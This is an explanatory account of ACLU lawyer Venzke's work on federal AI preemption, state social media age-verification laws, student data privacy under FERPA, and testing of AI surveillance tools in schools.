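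Trump made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), the main federal program for extending high-speed internet. These funds are the money left after states pay for building networks. Trump also told agencies to consider conditions on other grants. The law firm Orrick noted in *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025) that these restrictions resembled the ones Congress had declined to enact that summer.

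Venzke had been right that broadband money was at risk. BEAD's timeline also supports his argument about notice, because Congress created the program in 2021 and states learned their shares in 2023, well before the fight over the moratorium. The administration has a stronger argument that the funding condition is related to the program's purpose, since many AI services depend on fast networks, and a court might accept that connection under *Dole*.

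The government was slow to release the money, which made the condition harder to test. In June 2026, about $20 billion was still on hold, and the official in charge promised new guidance that summer, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that states were still waiting on September 30. The uncertainty could discourage states from passing AI laws even if the condition would fail in court.

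California's response to a different BEAD condition suggests how a lawsuit might start. The program forbids state net neutrality laws, but *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accepted $1.4 billion in November 2026 and said it would stand by its own. A state with an AI law could do the same and leave the federal government to decide whether to take the money back.

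Trump's order also told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Venzke argued that the agency does not have this kind of power. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 article, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), did not include an FCC standard among the main federal efforts it discussed.

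The FTC, the consumer protection agency, went further in July 2026, when it sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Venzke's argument about the FCC does not settle this dispute, because the FTC polices unfair and deceptive practices across most of the economy, including by AI companies. The harder question for the FTC is whether a policy statement, which is not a binding rule, can override a state law.

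Many lawyers doubted that the order would survive in court. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote in *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) that neither the Constitution nor Congress had given the president power to preempt state AI rules by executive order. Legal experts told Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter much the same.

The best chance for an early ruling came in Colorado, where the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI challenged the state's AI Act. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying consumers. EPIC said the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have encouraged the change, but they were not the only cause, since Colorado had already delayed the original act in 2025.

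Six months after the order, other states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Congress could make both of Venzke's arguments largely irrelevant by passing a statute that overrides state law. The leading proposal in late 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The issue was still unsettled in early December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covered a debate between a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate.

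The ACLU had opposed an Obernolte–Trahan draft earlier in 2026, saying it would largely prohibit states from regulating AI developers. Its spokesperson this time was Jina John, the senior policy counsel for AI, privacy and technology.

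## From policy counsel to litigator at the ACLU

Venzke changed jobs at the ACLU by April 2026, when a copy of one of its press releases labeled him "Former Senior Policy Counsel." By June 5, his ACLU biography listed him as a senior staff attorney in the Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project. The move probably came after July 2025, when he was still speaking for the organization on federal AI policy.

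Other organizations were slower to update his title. The National Fair Housing Alliance still listed him as senior policy counsel in March 2026, and the Woodhull Freedom Foundation did in July, a month after the ACLU's page had the new title. The old title on a partner's website is therefore weak evidence of the job he held at the time.

His new project works on free speech, privacy and technology, largely through lawsuits. Vera Eidelman, a colleague with the same title, represented a high school cheerleader in a free speech case, *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.*, and litigated against the facial recognition company Clearview AI, according to the ACLU. In a more recent case, Amanda McGonigle, who mocks Vice President Vance on social media, sued after officials turned her away from a vice-presidential event in Maine in May 2026. The ACLU reported in *Government Recognizes CatsOnACouch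 Creator's Right to Attend Public Events* (2026) that she asked the court in October to dismiss the case, after the government promised to admit her on the same terms as anyone else.

As policy counsel, Venzke could ask Congress for any law he thought wise and accept part of it as a compromise. A litigator has to argue from existing rights. Judges can strike down a social media law under the First Amendment, but they cannot write the national privacy law he had wanted from Congress.

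### Three briefs on social media laws

Venzke's known court work in the new post consists of three amicus, or "friend of the court," briefs from May and June 2026. Amicus briefs present an outsider's arguments in someone else's case. Venzke is not known to have represented a party in any case that year.

| Case | Brief filed | State law | Position when the ACLU filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NetChoice v. Jones*, Fourth Circuit | May 22 | Virginia: one hour a day on each social media service for children under 16, unless a parent changes the limit | A district court had blocked the law |
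| *NetChoice v. Murrill*, Fifth Circuit | June 2 | Louisiana: age verification, and parental consent for accounts held by children under 16 | A district court had permanently blocked the law |
| *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* and a related case, Fifth Circuit | June 24 | Texas: app stores must verify ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app | The Fifth Circuit had let Texas enforce the law during the appeal |

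The ACLU supported the challengers each time. NetChoice is a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, so Venzke was siding with companies whose use of personal data he had long wanted to restrict.

Venzke is the first lawyer listed on the covers of the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) in the Virginia case and the brief it filed in Louisiana. He may have done much of the drafting, but the order of names does not prove it, and Eidelman signed the Louisiana brief as counsel of record. She is listed first on the ACLU's Texas brief, with Venzke among the other counsel. In the Virginia and Louisiana filings, he disclosed that he had applied for admission to the District of Columbia bar.

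CDT joined the Virginia and Louisiana briefs. Woodhull, the foundation that lists Venzke on its website, joined the Virginia and Texas briefs. This is the clearest link so far between the foundation and his work.

The lawyers made nearly the same argument in the Virginia and Louisiana briefs. They said that most of what teenagers do on social media is speech that the First Amendment protects, including politics, religion and support for people with illnesses. One example was an online church that a teenager had started. The lawyers argued that a state cannot require minors to get a parent's permission before taking part in such speech.

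They also argued that the laws burden adults, because a platform must check everyone's age to identify minors. Some adults have no government ID, and software that estimates age from a face makes more mistakes with some racial groups. People who want to speak anonymously may stay away. Those who hand over their documents risk having them stolen by hackers, as happened to about 70,000 users of the chat service Discord in 2025. Venzke had raised a similar concern at CDT, where he objected to programs that made families give up more data than necessary.

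### Would a flat ban survive in court?

In an interview on Margin of Thought that was online by early June 2026, Venzke predicted that courts would strike down "flat bans" on minors' use of social media because they burden minors' access to speech too broadly.

His main precedent was *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the country had no tradition of keeping violent stories from children and pointed to the gore in Grimms' fairy tales. California's studies showed at most a correlation between games and aggression. Scalia also rejected the idea that the law merely helped parents, because it imposed the state's own view of what children should play.

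Venzke went a little further than the Supreme Court has when he described the speech rights of a 6-year-old and a 26-year-old as "coterminous," apart from sexually explicit material and speech in school. The Court usually says that minors have "a significant measure" of First Amendment protection, which leaves states more room to treat children differently from adults. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana (2025) quoted that phrase when it ruled against the state's law that December.

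States now rely on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their users' ages. The ACLU represented the challengers. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that minors have no right to see pornography and that the burden on adults was incidental. That test is easier for a state to meet than strict scrutiny, which requires it to show that no less restrictive law would achieve a compelling goal. The ACLU of Ohio's *Netchoice, LLC v. Yost (amicus)* distinguishes *Paxton* on the ground that Ohio's law covers social media generally. The distinction is sound, because teenagers have a right to read most of what is on Instagram, but it does less to answer the argument that an age check is itself only a small burden.

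The states' case is stronger than a simple appeal to protect children. Louisiana (2026) defended its law as a response to online predators, addictive platform design and the mental health harms they cause. Thirty-three other states and the District of Columbia called Arkansas's similar law a valid answer to "predatory business practices," according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Gets Support of 33 States in Social Media Age-Check Row* (2025). On this view, a 14-year-old who opens an account is making a deal with a company that collects the child's data and uses it to hold their attention. A parent can look at a video game before buying it but cannot preview a feed that changes every minute. Requiring the parent's consent to the deal would still let the child read the news or a political argument elsewhere.

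"Elsewhere" is the weak point, because a teenager who loses an Instagram account also loses the people there. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that North Carolina could not bar even registered sex offenders from social media. The evidence of harm is also in dispute. TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes these laws, told the Fifth Circuit that research "strongly suggests that social media is not the cause" of adolescents' struggles. Under strict scrutiny, a court would probably strike down a law backed by weak evidence of causation, as happened in the video game case, but courts defer more to legislators under intermediate scrutiny.

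District judges have mostly agreed with Venzke, blocking laws in Utah, Arkansas, Ohio and Georgia in 2024 and 2025, before the Louisiana ruling. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law during an appeal, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional.

Appeals courts have been more favorable to the states. Florida's law is the closest to a flat ban because it keeps children under 14 off certain platforms even if their parents approve. In November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce it for the time being and found that the state would probably win. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's parental consent rule for children under 16. *6th Circuit Backs Ban on Ohio Minors Using Social Media* (Elizabeth Nolan Brown, 2026) quotes the court as calling the burden "marginal."

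Neither ruling settles whether Venzke's prediction is right. The Florida decision was preliminary, and Ohio's law is not a flat ban because parents can consent. But if judges consider losing access to social media a minor burden when a parent refuses consent, they may not consider a state ban a serious burden either. By the summer of 2026, his prediction looked much less likely to prove right than it would have a year earlier.

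### Regulating data instead of speech

Venzke suggested that legislators regulate the personal data that platforms use to build feeds, target advertisements and connect children with strangers. He said government has "more latitude" over data than over speech, though not unlimited. He also wanted legislators to consider how to make parental controls easier to use, because many families never turn them on.

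For the same reason, he wanted data minimization to protect everyone. He saw no reason why companies should be able to do as they like with a child's data once the child turns 13 and COPPA stops applying. Adults would not need a parent's permission, but they could have the same rights to give consent, review their data and delete it. Companies could also follow a rule for all ages without finding out how old anyone is, a practical advantage that fits well with his court briefs.

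Some states have moved in this direction. Maryland's privacy law, which took effect in October 2025, generally limits companies to the data they reasonably need for a product or service the customer requested. But it can be hard to decide what the customer requested. A weather app has an obvious purpose, but a social media company can say that its users signed up for a personalized feed, and that it needs a record of everything they watch to provide one.

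Data laws can also conflict with the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescription records for drug marketing. The law singled out marketers, so a general data minimization rule should be safer. A rule about feeds is riskier, because the Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression. The Court did not decide whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behavior, the kind Venzke most wanted a rule to cover.

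Venzke's comments on contract law were weaker. He said that parents can cancel a minor's contract, but under the ordinary common-law rule that power belongs to the minor. He had already said he was not in a position to discuss minors' contracts in depth, and his case for a privacy law does not depend on the point.

### What parents can do about FERPA

Venzke dismissed "FERPA compliant" as a marketing slogan. He advised parents to ask the school which products it uses, what data each one collects, and whether they can read the contract. He also advised them to ask how to correct a record that a vendor holds and whether their child can use an alternative without AI. He wanted schools to publish much of this information before parents asked, although FERPA does not require it.

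His claim that the Education Department had never enforced FERPA is apparently true if enforcement means taking away a school's federal money, but too broad if enforcement includes formal findings. In 2017, for instance, the Department found that Agora Cyber Charter School in Pennsylvania had violated FERPA by requiring families to accept a vendor's terms of use to enroll.

The Department's 2025 investigation of California over students' gender identity found in January 2026 that the state's education department had violated the act. Such a finding can lead to a loss of funds but is not itself a penalty. The case also had little to do with companies' misuse of student data, the problem Venzke had in mind.

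The ACLU cannot sue under FERPA, so it has issued guidance instead, including in 2025 on what schools should do if Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asks about undocumented students. Soundar-Shah raised a harder case, in which the Education Department obtains student records for a permitted purpose and then passes them to ICE. Venzke replied that the written agreement FERPA requires would forbid this, but nobody knows whether a school could enforce the agreement against the Department. Another option might be a lawsuit under the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits how federal agencies share personal records.

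### Testing AI before schools rely on it

Much of the AI that worries Venzke in schools is in cameras that companies sell to them, which are meant to recognize faces, spot a gun under a jacket or detect aggression in a hallway. He said many of these products were untested, even though an error could lead to an encounter between a student and the police.

Two cases support his concern. In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, a maker of AI weapons scanners, of exaggerating what its products could detect in schools. The FTC's complaint described a scanner that missed a knife, which a student then used in a stabbing. In October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed a teenager after an AI camera system apparently mistook a bag of chips for a gun. These cases show that the products can miss real weapons and flag harmless objects, but proper testing would be needed to measure how often they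 do.

Venzke also described a student who wrote questions about their sexuality in a private diary kept in a Google Doc. He said a large language model flagged the word "gay" as bullying, and the alert outed the student. He did not name the school or product. He and Quay-de la Vallee had noted in 2021 that older keyword scanners made similar mistakes, so replacing a word list with a newer model may not fix the problem.

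He wanted testing wherever AI has a serious effect on a student, such as deciding whether a child moves up a grade or goes to the principal for discipline. Because Congress and the Education Department were doing little, he looked to the states to require proof that a product works and does not discriminate. A chatbot would be harder to test than an online graphing calculator. The same chatbot can serve as a search engine, a tutor or an unlicensed counselor, so testing one use would reveal little about the others, and it may give different answers to the same question.

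Teachers face a more ordinary version of the problem when they use a chatbot to draft an individualized education program, the plan a school writes for a student with a disability. Venzke said that removing the student's name is a smart first step but not enough. A plan that describes a rare condition, a grade and a family situation could easily identify the student even without a name.

He thought teachers should not have to make this judgment alone, and urged them to press their districts and states for approved tools and clear purchasing rules. A district can negotiate a contract that limits what the company does with the records, while a teacher who buys a chatbot subscription usually accepts the company's terms.
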